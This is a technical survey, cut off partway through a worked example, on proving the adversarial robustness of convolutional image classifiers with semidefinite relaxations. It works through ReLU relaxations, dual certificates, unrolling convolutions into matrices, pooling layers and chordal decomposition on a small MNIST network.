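# Verifying convolutional neural networks with semidefinite relaxations

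## The verification problem and its semidefinite relaxation

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a given set. The most studied property is robustness, which means that a small change to an image does not change the class the network assigns to it. Testing cannot establish robustness because there are infinitely many such changes, and networks that withstood one attack have often failed against a later one.

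Exact proofs take a lot of computation, so many verifiers solve a relaxation, which is an easier problem whose feasible set contains that of the original. Its optimum is therefore a safe bound on the original optimum. In a semidefinite program (SDP), the relaxation has a linear objective and linear constraints on a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalue. SDP relaxations of neural networks give tight bounds, but the computation they need grows steeply with the number of units. This growth is most limiting for convolutional networks, the usual design for images. They apply the same small set of weights to every part of an image, so they have many units but few distinct weights and few direct connections per unit. Since 2018, researchers have been looking for ways to use this structure to reduce the computation.

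The worked example throughout is a small network that classifies images from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Its layers are Conv(1,16,4,2,1), Conv(16,32,4,2,1), Linear(1568,100) and Linear(100,10). The arguments of Conv are the input channels, output channels, kernel size, stride and padding. The network has 784 inputs, followed by layers of 3,136, 1,568, 100 and 10 units.

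### Robustness, margins and verifiers

A classifier f takes an input x, computes one score per class, and picks the class with the highest score. Take an image x̂ that the network classifies correctly as class i, and a set of perturbed images around it. The network is locally robust at x̂ if it assigns class i to every image in the set. Two sets are common:

- The ℓ∞ set allows each pixel to move by at most ε, so |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ| ≤ ε for every j. This is a box. On MNIST, with pixels between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 is a frequent test value.
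- The ℓ2 set limits the total change, so Σ(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)² ≤ ρ². This is a ball. A large change to one pixel leaves less room for the others.

The smallest box around a ball of radius ρ has corners at distance √n·ρ from the centre, where n is the number of pixels. For MNIST, that is 28 times the radius. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the looseness of many fast verifiers under ℓ2 perturbations to their replacing the ball with this box.

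For each wrong class j, the verifier bounds the worst-case margin, which is the maximum of f(x)ⱼ − f(x)ᵢ over the perturbation set. If this margin is negative for every wrong class, the network is robust at x̂. With ten classes, there are nine such maximization problems per image. Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a stated perturbation size. An attack gives an upper bound on verified accuracy, because an image with a known adversarial example cannot be robust. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes gradient steps to increase the margin while staying inside the perturbation set.

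A complete verifier can settle every such problem, given enough time and memory. It splits the problem into cases, typically according to which units are switched on, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, ran the complete verifier α,β-CROWN on several trained copies of the example network. On two copies trained for ε = 0.1 and tested at ε = 0.15, the verifier ran out of memory.

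An incomplete verifier computes an upper bound on the margin. If the bound is negative, the network is proven robust. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the network may have an adversarial example or the bound may be loose. Verifiers based on relaxations are incomplete, so their usefulness depends on how tight the relaxation is.

### One ReLU at a time

The hard part of the margin problem is the activation function. A unit computes a weighted sum s of its inputs and outputs z = max(0, s), the ReLU function. Three conditions express this exactly:

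z ≥ 0,  z ≥ s,  z(z − s) = 0.

The equation forces z to equal either 0 or s, and the two inequalities force it to be the larger. Everything is now linear or quadratic, but the equation makes the feasible set non-convex.

The simplest way out is to replace the equation by a straight line. Suppose that s lies between known bounds l < 0 < u. The linear relaxation keeps z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s and adds

z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l),

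the line through the two ends of the ReLU graph. The three lines enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex set that contains the graph on that interval. Doing this for every unit turns the margin problem into a linear program (LP). Bound propagation, the fastest family of verifiers, amounts to solving such linear relaxations approximately, one layer at a time.

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single unit, so the linear program loses precision because it relaxes each unit separately. Once the inputs are fixed, it allows each unit any output within its own triangle, regardless of the other units' outputs. For example, two units that apply weights of different signs to the same pixels can both be at the top of their triangles, even though no image would put them there together.

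### From quadratic constraints to a matrix

In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) kept the quadratic equation and relaxed a different part of the problem. The construction for a network with inputs x and one hidden layer z = ReLU(Wx) is as follows.

1. Write the input bounds as quadratic constraints too. The condition l ≤ xⱼ ≤ u is equivalent to (xⱼ − l)(xⱼ − u) ≤ 0, or xⱼ² ≤ (l + u)xⱼ − lu.
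2. Stack the constant 1 and all variables in a vector v = (1, x, z), and form the lifted matrix P = vvᵀ. Its entries are the products of all pairs of variables. Its first row holds the variables themselves, since 1 · xⱼ = xⱼ.
3. Rewrite every constraint in terms of P. The ReLU equation zᵢ² = zᵢ(Wx)ᵢ becomes P[zᵢzᵢ] = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ P[xⱼzᵢ], which is linear in the entries of P. So are the inequalities and the input bounds, and so is the margin.
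4. Ask which matrices have the form vvᵀ. They are the matrices with a 1 in the top left corner, no negative eigenvalue, and rank one. Drop the rank condition and keep the others.

The rank condition was the only non-convex constraint, so dropping it leaves an SDP. Every real run of the network still corresponds to a feasible P, so the optimum is an upper bound on the margin. An ℓ2 ball can also be expressed as a single linear constraint on the diagonal and first row of P.

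For deeper networks, the vector v also contains the later hidden layers, and each layer adds its own ReLU constraints. Raghunathan and colleagues also bound every hidden unit by interval arithmetic and impose the quadratic form of those bounds, as in step 1. When they left these constraints out, certification failed on more than 90% of the test images.

There is a geometric way to read the relaxation. Any matrix without negative eigenvalues is a table of dot products, so each variable becomes a vector, written in bold here, and the constant 1 becomes a unit vector **e**. The ordinary value of a variable is its projection on **e**. The ReLU equation then requires **z** to be perpendicular to **z** − **s**, which puts **z** on the sphere that has **s** as a diameter. The highest projection that **z** can reach is

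(**e**·**s** + |**s**|)/2.

The bound is loose to the extent that |**s**| exceeds the projection of **s**. The interval constraints on hidden units tighten the bound by capping the squared lengths.

The SDP relaxation improves on the triangle relaxation only when there are several units. For a single unit with s in [−1, 2], the triangle allows z up to 0.667 at s = 0, while the SDP gives a looser bound of 0.707.

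### Two inputs and two ReLUs by hand

Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the gain with a network small enough to solve on paper. Both inputs lie in [−ε, ε], the two units are

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and the goal is to maximise z₁ + z₂.

The true optimum is 2ε. If both units are active, their sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2ε. If only one is active, its value is at most |x₁| + |x₂|, which is also at most 2ε.

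**The linear bound is 3ε.** Each weighted sum s ranges over [−2ε, 2ε], so the upper line of each triangle gives z ≤ s/2 + ε. Adding the two inequalities gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2ε ≤ 3ε. The point x = (ε, 0) attains this bound. There, the linear program allows each unit the value 1.5ε, while each unit in the real network outputs ε.

**The SDP bound is (1 + √2)ε, about 2.41ε.** Applying the formula for the highest projection to both units and adding gives

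z₁ + z₂ ≤ **e**·**x₁** + (|**x₁** + **x₂**| + |**x₁** − **x₂**|)/2.

The result would again be 3ε if both lengths were 2ε, but only one of them can be 2ε at a time. By the parallelogram law, their squares add up to 2|**x₁**|² + 2|**x₂**|², which is at most 4ε², so the lengths add up to at most 2√2·ε. Since the first term is at most ε, the bound follows. The bound is attained when **x₁** = ε**e** and **x₂** is a vector of length ε perpendicular to **e**.

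At that optimum, the entry for x₂ is 0 but the entry for x₂² is ε², which is impossible for an actual input. The relaxation allows this matrix, which has rank two, because it drops the rank condition. The SDP still removes nearly 60% of the linear bound's excess. It proves the true claim that z₁ + z₂ < 2.5ε, which the linear relaxation cannot prove. Neither relaxation can prove that z₁ + z₂ < 2.2ε, although this is also true.

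The gap between the linear and SDP bounds widens as the network grows. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a network with d inputs in [−1, 1] and m hidden units with random weights of +1 or −1, and maximise the sum of the hidden units. The linear bound is at least md/2. With high probability, the SDP bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m = d, the ratio of the linear bound to the SDP bound grows like √d.

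Trained networks show the same pattern. The paper tested three fully connected MNIST networks on 1,000 images each, at ε = 0.1. Here are its results as verified accuracies, with the attack's ceiling alongside:

| Hidden layers and training method | PGD ceiling | SDP | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 units, penalty on the network's gradient | 85% | 80% | 3% |
| 500 units, trained to make the linear bound tight | 82% | 80% | 78% |
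| 200, 100 and 50 units, trained against PGD attacks | 91% | 82% | 0% |

The linear program does well only on the network trained for linear verification. The main advantage of the SDP is that it gives useful results for networks trained without a verifier in mind. A newer comparison by Maleki and colleagues supports this. On a 500-unit network trained with the gradient penalty, the SDP verified 86.15% of images and the linear program 12.31%, while PGD attacks gave an upper bound of 90%. These percentages are consistent with a sample as small as 130 images, which would be understandable because the SDP took about 329 minutes per image.

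### The dual: multipliers and one large matrix inequality

Solving the SDP above finds the worst matrix P. One can also search directly for a proof that no bad case exists, by giving each constraint a weight, called a multiplier. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) took this approach in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, and later papers call their verifier DeepSDP.

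Let v again contain the constant 1, the inputs and all hidden units. For nonnegative multipliers γ, λ, ν and η, every real run of the network on an allowed input satisfies

- γⱼ(xⱼ − lⱼ)(uⱼ − xⱼ) ≥ 0 for each input,
- λᵢzᵢ(sᵢ − zᵢ) = 0, νᵢ(zᵢ − sᵢ) ≥ 0 and ηᵢzᵢ ≥ 0 for each ReLU.

All of these are quadratic in v. The sum of the input terms therefore has the form vᵀM_in v for some symmetric matrix M_in, and the sum of the ReLU terms has the form vᵀM_mid v. The property to prove, for instance that a margin stays below a number t, takes the form vᵀM_out v ≤ 0. The verifier then looks for multipliers such that

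M_in + M_mid + M_out has no positive eigenvalue.

If it finds them, the proof takes one line. For a real run, the three quadratic forms sum to at most zero and the first two are nonnegative, so the third is at most zero.

For the two-unit network with ε = 1, the following multipliers prove the bound t = 1 + √2. Each ReLU equation gets λ = 0.707, the constraint x₁² ≤ 1 gets 0.854, the constraint x₂² ≤ 1 gets 0.354, and the linear constraints get 0. Up to sign and a factor of two, the matrix that must then have no negative eigenvalue is this:

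| | 1 | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.207 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **x₁** | 0 | 0.854 | 0 | −0.354 | −0.354 |
| **x₂** | 0 | 0 | 0.354 | −0.354 | 0.354 |
| **z₁** | −0.5 | −0.354 | −0.354 | 0.707 | 0 |
| **z₂** | −0.5 | −0.354 | 0.354 | 0 | 0.707 |

One can confirm the eigenvalue condition by completing squares. The quadratic form of this matrix equals

½(1 − x₁)² + 0.707(z₁ − (s₁ + √2)/2)² + 0.707(z₂ − (s₂ + √2)/2)²,

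where s₁ = x₁ + x₂ and s₂ = x₁ − x₂. A sum of squares is never negative.

The matrix has nonzero entries only on the diagonal, in the row and column of the constant, and between an input and a hidden unit connected to it. The entries between the two inputs and between the two hidden units are zero. Deeper ReLU networks in this form follow the same pattern. The ReLU terms put λᵢWᵢⱼ between unit j of one layer and unit i of the next, so the entry is zero where the weight is zero. A property that couples inputs and outputs quadratically, which DeepSDP also permits, adds entries between the input and the last hidden layer. The eigenvalue condition applies to the whole matrix, so a solver that ignores the zeros has to compute with the full matrix. *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (Xue, Lindemann and Alur, 2022) uses the zeros between layers to split this large condition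 into smaller ones.

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed multipliers for pairs of units, because all units share the same activation function. Xue and colleagues use only one multiplier per unit in their basic version and cite a counterexample against coupled multipliers. For ReLU evaluated at a single input, however, the pairwise inequality is easy to check, because the function never decreases and never rises faster than its argument. A different reason to omit the inequality when studying sparsity is that it adds nonzero entries between units that otherwise have none.

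The two views are related. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) derives DeepSDP as the dual of a relaxed quadratic problem. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) start from similar multipliers and show that their dual has the same optimum as the 2018 SDP. In the dual, any multipliers that satisfy the matrix inequality give a valid bound, even if they are far from optimal, so a solver can stop early and still return a proven bound.

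### What a dense SDP costs

The standard algorithms for SDPs are interior-point methods, which solve a sequence of linear systems. Every step has to factorise matrices as large as P, and factorising a dense matrix with n rows takes on the order of n³ operations, which is roughly the best case. If the solver treats each entry of P as an unknown, there are about n²/2 unknowns, so the linear system has about n⁴/4 coefficients and takes on the order of n⁶ operations to solve. Dathathri and colleagues report that the usual interior-point approach needs time on the order of n⁶ and memory on the order of n⁴, while Chiu and colleagues describe existing SDP verifiers as approximately cubic. Which figure applies depends on how one sets up the problem for the solver.

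For the example network, the lifted matrix needs a row for the constant, for each input and for each hidden unit:

1 + 784 + 3,136 + 1,568 + 100 = 5,589 rows.

The ten outputs need no rows because they are linear functions of the last hidden layer. (Chiu and colleagues list the same network with 5,598 neurons because they count the outputs and leave out the constant.) The matrix has about 15.6 million distinct entries and is easy to store, taking up around 250 megabytes at double precision. But the linear system with one unknown per entry would take up about two petabytes in dense form.

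Published running times allow a rough extrapolation. The networks in the 2018 experiments have lifted matrices of 1,135 or 1,285 rows, and Raghunathan and colleagues report about 25 minutes per SDP computation on a four-core processor. If time grows with the cube of the number of rows, the example network would need between one and a half and two days. If it grows with the sixth power, it would need four to eight months. Maleki and colleagues measured 329 minutes on a matrix of 1,285 rows, and cubic scaling from that figure gives about nineteen days per image. The 2018 figure may cover only one wrong class rather than all nine, which would explain much of the difference. Even the shortest of these estimates is too long for testing hundreds of images.

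### The open problem

Researchers built and tested tight SDP verifiers mainly on fully connected networks, while the image networks that people want to verify are convolutional. Raghunathan and colleagues pointed this out in 2018. In principle, their SDP applies directly to a convolutional network, since one can write each convolution as an ordinary, very large weight matrix, but the solvers of the time could not handle the result. They also reported that under PGD attack, a four-layer fully connected MNIST network had an error of 9%, while a convolutional network with similar training had less than 3%, so the networks that the solvers could not handle were the more robust ones.

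Chiu and colleagues ran a full SDP verifier on a small fully connected MNIST network, whose lifted matrix would have 985 rows, under ℓ2 perturbations. It verified 53% of the images, close to the PGD upper bound of 54%, while a linear program verified 9%. On the example network, the upper bound was 84.5% and the linear program verified 10%, so a tighter relaxation had much more room to improve. They report no full SDP result for this network because the computation would have taken too long. Maleki and colleagues use the same architecture in 2026 but report full SDP results only for a fully connected network.

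An important exception is the work of Dathathri and colleagues, who obtained SDP bounds for convolutional networks in 2020 with a solver that never stores the matrix. Each step takes little computation because it runs the network forwards and backwards, but the SDP stays the same size. Raghunathan and colleagues had hoped for a different remedy, one that exploits the sparsity and structure of the convolutions in the SDP itself.

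## Writing a convolution layer as a matrix

The SDP relaxation describes each layer by a weight matrix followed by a ReLU. A convolution layer also computes weighted sums of its inputs, so it has a weight matrix too, called the unrolled matrix. Software for running networks rarely builds this matrix because it is large and mostly zeros. But many verifiers accept only fully connected networks, including the current version of the verifier in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026). Unrolling makes a convolutional network usable with these verifiers by turning it into a fully connected one.

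### What a convolution layer computes

A convolution layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across its input. At each position it multiplies the kernel by the patch of input beneath it, the window, and adds up the products. The layer has three further settings:

- Channels are parallel images of the same size, such as the red, green and blue parts of a photograph. The layer has a separate k × k grid of weights for every pair of input and output channels, and it sums the results over the input channels.
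- The stride s is the distance the kernel moves between positions.
- The padding p is the number of zeros added at each edge of the input.

Counting all positions from 0, the output of channel c at position (i, j), before the ReLU, is

y[c, i, j] = b[c] + Σ K[c, d, q, r] · x[d, s·i + q − p, s·j + r − p],

where b[c] is the bias of the channel, x is 0 outside the image, and the sum runs over the input channels d and the kernel positions q and r. If the input has n pixels along a side, the output has

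⌊(n + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1

units along that side, as Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, derive by counting kernel positions. In the example network, this gives 14 for the first layer and 7 for the second. With 16 and 32 output channels, the layers have 16 × 14 × 14 = 3,136 and 32 × 7 × 7 = 1,568 units.

### From a short signal to an image

Take a signal of six numbers and a kernel of three weights, with stride 1 and no padding. There are four kernel positions, so the matrix has four rows and six columns:

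| | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y₀** | w₀ | w₁ | w₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **y₁** | 0 | w₀ | w₁ | w₂ | 0 | 0 |
| **y₂** | 0 | 0 | w₀ | w₁ | w₂ | 0 |
| **y₃** | 0 | 0 | 0 | w₀ | w₁ | w₂ |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right. The nonzero entries form a band, and the entries along each diagonal are equal, so the matrix is Toeplitz.

Stride 2 and padding 1, the settings in the example network, change the matrix to this:

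| | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y₀** | w₁ | w₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **y₁** | 0 | w₀ | w₁ | w₂ | 0 | 0 |
| **y₂** | 0 | 0 | 0 | w₀ | w₁ | w₂ |

Each row is now shifted two places from the row above. This is the same as computing the stride-1 convolution and keeping every second output. *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) uses this equivalence to analyse strided layers. The first row has no w₀ because that weight falls on a padding zero. If the signal wrapped around at its ends, the missing weight would appear at the far end of the row, and at stride 1 the matrix would be circulant, the form that Fourier methods need. *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (2020) notes that padding prevents the matrix from being circulant.

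For an image, first flatten the pixels into a vector, row by row. Dumoulin and Visin write out the case of a 4 × 4 image and a 3 × 3 kernel, which gives a 4 × 16 matrix. In blocks, it is

| | image row 0 | image row 1 | image row 2 | image row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **output row 0** | K₀ | K₁ | K₂ | 0 |
| **output row 1** | 0 | K₀ | K₁ | K₂ |

Each block K_q is a small banded matrix, made from row q of the kernel in the same way as the matrix for the signal. The image matrix is therefore banded, with banded blocks. Of its 64 entries, 36 are nonzero, and these all come from the kernel's nine weights.

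With several channels, the unrolled matrix is a grid of such matrices, with one row of blocks per output channel and one column per input channel. The second layer of the example network has 32 × 16 blocks of 49 × 196 entries each. Flattening the channels in a different order changes the block pattern but not the singular values, as *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) points out. Reordering does not change the SDP bound either, since it only permutes the rows and columns of the lifted matrix.

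All of this fits into one rule. The entry in the row of output (c, i, j) and the column of input (d, u, v) is

K[c, d, u − s·i + p, v − s·j + p]

if the last two indices lie between 0 and k − 1, and 0 otherwise. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, state the same result as a product of two matrices, one that inserts the padding zeros and one that convolves the padded image. Their printed formula for the output size has p where it needs 2p, so it would give the first layer of the example network 13 units along a side instead of 14.

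### Im2col and recurrent networks

Many deep learning libraries compute convolutions through a different matrix product, im2col (short for "image to column"). As *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes it, im2col copies every window of the input into a column of a new matrix and multiplies this matrix by the flattened kernel. Unlike the unrolled matrix, the new matrix contains the input instead of the weights. For the six-number signal at stride 1, its columns are (x₀, x₁, x₂), (x₁, x₂, x₃), (x₂, x₃, x₄) and (x₃, x₄, x₅), and the flattened kernel is the row (w₀, w₁, w₂).

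Because windows overlap, im2col stores many pixels more than once. *Characterizing and Demystifying the Implicit Convolution Algorithm on Commercial Matrix-Multiplication Accelerators* (2021) reports that this can multiply the memory needed for the input by up to kernel height times kernel width. In both convolution layers of the example network the factor is four, because the stride of 2 reduces the overlap. The copies are acceptable when running a network on a known image, but in verification the pixels are unknowns, so each copy would add a variable and an equation tying it to the original. The unrolled matrix needs no copies and stays the same for every image.

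"Unrolling" can also mean writing a recurrent network, which applies the same layer at every time step, as a feedforward network with one copy of the layer per step. Unlike unrolling a convolution, this adds units to the network.

### Counting zeros and repeated weights

The nonzeros in the example network's matrices can be counted by hand. In the first layer, the kernel is four pixels wide and takes 14 positions along each side of the image. At the first and last positions, one of the four pixels is padding, so there are 14 × 4 − 2 = 54 pairs of an output position and an image pixel along each side. In two dimensions there are 54² = 2,916 pairs per output channel, so the 16 channels give 46,656 nonzeros. In the second layer, the count along a side is 7 × 4 − 2 = 26, so each pair of an input and an output channel has 26² = 676 nonzeros, and the 512 channel pairs have 346,112 in total.

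| Layer | Unrolled matrix | Nonzeros | Share of entries | Distinct weights | Average uses per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv(1,16,4,2,1) | 3,136 × 784 | 46,656 | 1.9% | 256 | 182 |
| Conv(16,32,4,2,1) | 1,568 × 3,136 | 346,112 | 7.0% | 8,192 | 42 |
| Linear(1568,100) | 100 × 1,568 | 156,800 | 100% | 156,800 | 1 |

The counts assume that no kernel weight is zero. They also give the number of multiplications in one run of the layer, as *A Simple Sparse Matrix Vector Multiplication Approach to Padded Convolution* (2024) observes for matrices of this type.

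The table shows two properties, zeros and repeated weights, and either can occur without the other. The zeros arise because each output depends on only one window, which covers at most 16 of the 784 pixels in the first layer and at most 256 of the 3,136 units in the second. The weights repeat because every position uses the same kernel. If every position had its own kernel, the first layer would have the same zeros but 46,656 different weights. Conversely, a kernel as long as the signal, wrapped around at the ends, gives a matrix with no zeros in which each weight appears in every row.

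Unrolling preserves both the zeros and the repeated weights, but a solver that accepts a general matrix can use at most the zeros. A sparse matrix format lists the position and value of each nonzero entry, but cannot record that some 182 of the values are the same weight. We can test whether a method uses the repetition by replacing all 46,656 nonzeros with unrelated numbers. A solver that uses only the zeros would have the same amount of data and could use the same elimination steps.

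Unrolling a convolution into a matrix creates zeros for the inputs outside each window, and these zeros follow from the architecture alone. The term "sparse convolution" can instead refer to skipping zero weights inside the kernel, as in *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Sparse Convolution* (2026), which depend on the network's weights.

In larger layers, the zeros take up too much memory for a verifier to store. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on 32 × 32 maps, with the size preserved, unrolls to a matrix with 65,536 rows and columns. If the kernels are 3 × 3, the matrix has 4.3 billion entries but only 36,864 weights. Zhang and Xu recommend a sparse format for this reason. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plot the zeros of the example network's first layer in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, and their GPU code computes only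 the nonzero terms from each window.

### Why unrolling alone does not make the SDP smaller

The unrolled network computes the same function as the original, so unrolling loses no precision. It also leaves the size of the SDP unchanged, because that depends on the number of units, not the number of weights. Dathathri and colleagues make this explicit by taking the vector of all activations as the variable and treating each linear, convolutional or average pooling layer as an affine map between parts of that vector.

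The fully connected 500-unit network from the 2018 experiments has 397,000 weights, not counting biases, and a lifted matrix of 1,285 rows. The example network has fewer than half as many weights, 166,248, but its lifted matrix has 5,589 rows.

The zeros carry over to the dual matrix inequality. For the example network, about 3.6% of the distinct entries can be nonzero, compared with about 48% for a fully connected network with the same layer sizes. But the eigenvalue condition still applies to the whole matrix, and the primal matrix P generally has no zeros.

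Zhang and Xu had the same difficulty with a different kind of verifier. Their method represents the reachable outputs as a hybrid zonotope, a set described by continuous variables and variables that are either −1 or 1, and this description grows with the number of units. They therefore unrolled a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and removed units that contribute little to the next layer, widening that layer's bias into an interval to cover the error. Removing a unit that is provably inactive on the whole perturbation set adds no error. With pixel changes of up to 0.001, the network shrank from 62,464 hidden units to 3,295. Computing the reachable set, including the removal, took 3.19 seconds on average over the perturbation sizes. The reduction came from bounds on the units for a given image and perturbation size, not from the zeros or repetition in the unrolled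 matrix.

### Average pooling and batch normalisation

Many convolutional networks contain pooling layers, which shrink the maps by summarising each window as one number. Average pooling takes the mean, which is a linear operation. Its unrolled matrix is the same as that of a convolution applied to each channel separately, with all weights equal to 1/k² for a k × k window.

Since no ReLU follows the pooling, one can multiply the pooling matrix into the next layer's matrix without adding variables to the SDP, but the combined matrix has fewer zeros. Suppose that 2 × 2 average pooling with stride 2 follows the first ReLU layer of the example network. Each unit of the second convolution layer then depends on a 4 × 4 window of pooled values, which covers 8 × 8 of the original units, or up to 1,024 units instead of 256 over 16 channels. Keeping the pooled values as separate variables preserves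 the small windows but adds 784 rows.

Batch normalisation rescales and shifts each channel. During training, the scale and shift depend on the mean and variance of the current batch of images, but in a finished network they are constants. The layer then computes s ↦ g·s + h, with one g and one h per channel. If it directly follows a convolution, one can merge the two by multiplying the kernel of each output channel by g and adjusting the bias, which preserves the zeros and the repetition in the matrix. If it directly precedes a convolution with zero padding, merging the two gives different biases at the border and in the interior, because the shift h does not apply to the padding zeros. A general unrolled layer can still represent the result, because it is not limited to one bias per channel.

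### Max pooling

Max pooling outputs the largest value in each window, which is not linear. For two values, the conditions resemble those for ReLU:

z ≥ a,  z ≥ b,  (z − a)(z − b) = 0.

With b = 0, this is the ReLU function. With four values, the corresponding equation would have four factors, but the SDP only allows products of two variables. One can instead take the maximum in steps, m₁ = max(a₁, a₂), m₂ = max(m₁, a₃) and m₃ = max(m₂, a₄), with a quadratic equation for each step. If the bounds show that one value always exceeds the others, pooling selects that value and needs no new constraint.

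The steps can make the SDP larger even though pooling makes the network smaller. With 2 × 2 pooling after the first ReLU layer, the second convolution layer of the example network has 32 × 3 × 3 = 288 units. Average pooling, multiplied into the next layer, gives a lifted matrix of 4,309 rows. Max pooling adds three steps for each of the 784 windows, which brings the total to 6,661 rows, compared with 5,589 without pooling. Merging the pooling with the ReLU avoids the extra rows, since max(0, s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄) takes four steps and replaces four ReLUs. However, the relaxation then no longer contains the individual ReLU outputs, which may loosen the bound.

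Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CAPM*, use the same steps in a verifier based on linear relaxations. They write each one as

max(a, b) = b + max(a − b, 0),

so that the existing relaxation of ReLU applies. Each of these new ReLUs needs bounds on a − b. Computing them separately for every step would take too long, so the method subtracts the known bounds on a and b. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the pooling window.

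Many earlier verifiers had a theory for max pooling but no experiments with it, according to Bai and colleagues, so they added max-pooling layers to standard test networks and ran several verifiers on 100 images each. These are some of their MNIST results, given as the share of correctly classified images that the verifier proved robust and the average time per image:

| Network, training and ε | CAPM | DeepZ | DeepPoly | PRIMA |
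|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, standard, 0.03 | 65%, 1.1 s | 0%, 3.8 s | 40%, 9.5 s | 79%, 230 s |
| Small, against PGD, 0.03 | 97%, 1.2 s | 10%, 3.7 s | 91%, 6.8 s | 97%, 25 s |
| Large, standard, 0.01 | 73%, 338 s | 0%, 120 s | 86%, 1,493 s | 86%, 5,560 s |

PRIMA, which relaxes groups of units jointly, proved at least as many images robust as CAPM did on every MNIST network in this comparison, but it took between 3 and 200 times as long. On a small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.0024, CAPM proved 87.5% of images robust, compared with 26% for PRIMA.

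The paper also reports low verification rates for α,β-CROWN, for example 37% against 95% for CAPM on a small network trained against PGD. This comparison is weak evidence of how tight the bounds are, because whenever α,β-CROWN had to split the problem into cases, it needed more than 13 gigabytes of GPU memory or more than five minutes per image, and Bai and colleagues counted these images as unverified. They also configured α,β-CROWN to handle convolutions as explicit matrices, because the case splitting required this on networks with max pooling.

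These experiments do not include an SDP verifier, and none of the 14 networks that Chiu, Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026 has a pooling layer of either type. The row counts above therefore show how large an SDP with max pooling would be, but not how tight its bounds would be.

### Skip connections

A skip connection adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. In a simple residual block, the input x passes through a convolution and a ReLU to give z₁, and the next layer computes z₂ = ReLU(W₂z₁ + x). The sum is linear, so it needs no new variables or constraints.

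The skip connection does change which variables occur together. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) points out that in a plain feedforward network, the usual constraints for a unit involve only its own layer and the previous one. *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (2021) uses this structure to represent the network as a chain in which each layer is linked only to its neighbours. In the residual block, the ReLU equation for z₂ also contains products of z₂ with x, so it links layers that are not adjacent. Carrying x through the intermediate layer as additional units restores the chain, but each copied unit adds a row to the lifted matrix.

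## Splitting the relaxation layer by layer

In a plain feedforward network, the constraints on a layer involve only that layer and the one before it. A verifier can therefore replace the SDP's single large matrix constraint with smaller ones, one for each pair of adjacent layers, and still get the same bound. The split saves the most computation on networks with many narrow layers. It saves less on the example network, which has few layers and two wide, adjacent convolution layers.

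### Chordal graphs

The split starts from the interaction graph of the SDP. This graph has one node for each variable and one for the constant 1. Two nodes share an edge if the constraints or the objective multiply the two variables together. Three terms describe the structure of such a graph:

- A clique is a set of nodes that are all joined to one another. It is maximal if no other node is joined to all of its members.
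- A graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more nodes has a shortcut, meaning an edge between two nodes that are not neighbours on the cycle.
- Fill-in is the set of edges that one adds to a graph to make it chordal. Some fill-in always works, because a graph with all possible edges is chordal, but added edges enlarge the cliques.

Finding the smallest fill-in is NP-complete, so solvers use heuristics, as *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* explains. Once the graph is chordal, an algorithm can list its maximal cliques in linear time. A connected chordal graph with n nodes has at most n − 1 of them.

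The network with two inputs and two ReLUs shows why fill-in is necessary. Each ReLU equation multiplies its output by both inputs, so the graph contains the cycle x₁, z₁, x₂, z₂. No constraint multiplies x₁ by x₂ or z₁ by z₂, so the cycle has no chord. Adding an edge between x₁ and x₂ makes the graph chordal, with maximal cliques {1, x₁, x₂, z₁} and {1, x₁, x₂, z₂}.

### Two theorems about sparse matrices

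Let Z be a symmetric matrix with a zero entry wherever two nodes of a chordal graph are not joined. By the first theorem, Z has no negative eigenvalue if and only if it is a sum Z₁ + … + Z_t, with one term per maximal clique, where each term has no negative eigenvalue and is zero outside the rows and columns of its clique.

The second theorem is about filling in a symmetric matrix whose known entries are only those on the diagonal and those corresponding to the edges of a chordal graph. There is a choice of the missing entries that gives the matrix no negative eigenvalues if and only if the submatrix for each maximal clique has none.

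Both theorems are easy to check on a chain of three nodes a, b and c, where the maximal cliques are {a, b} and {b, c}. Take this matrix:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **b** | 1 | t | 1 |
| **c** | 0 | 1 | 2 |

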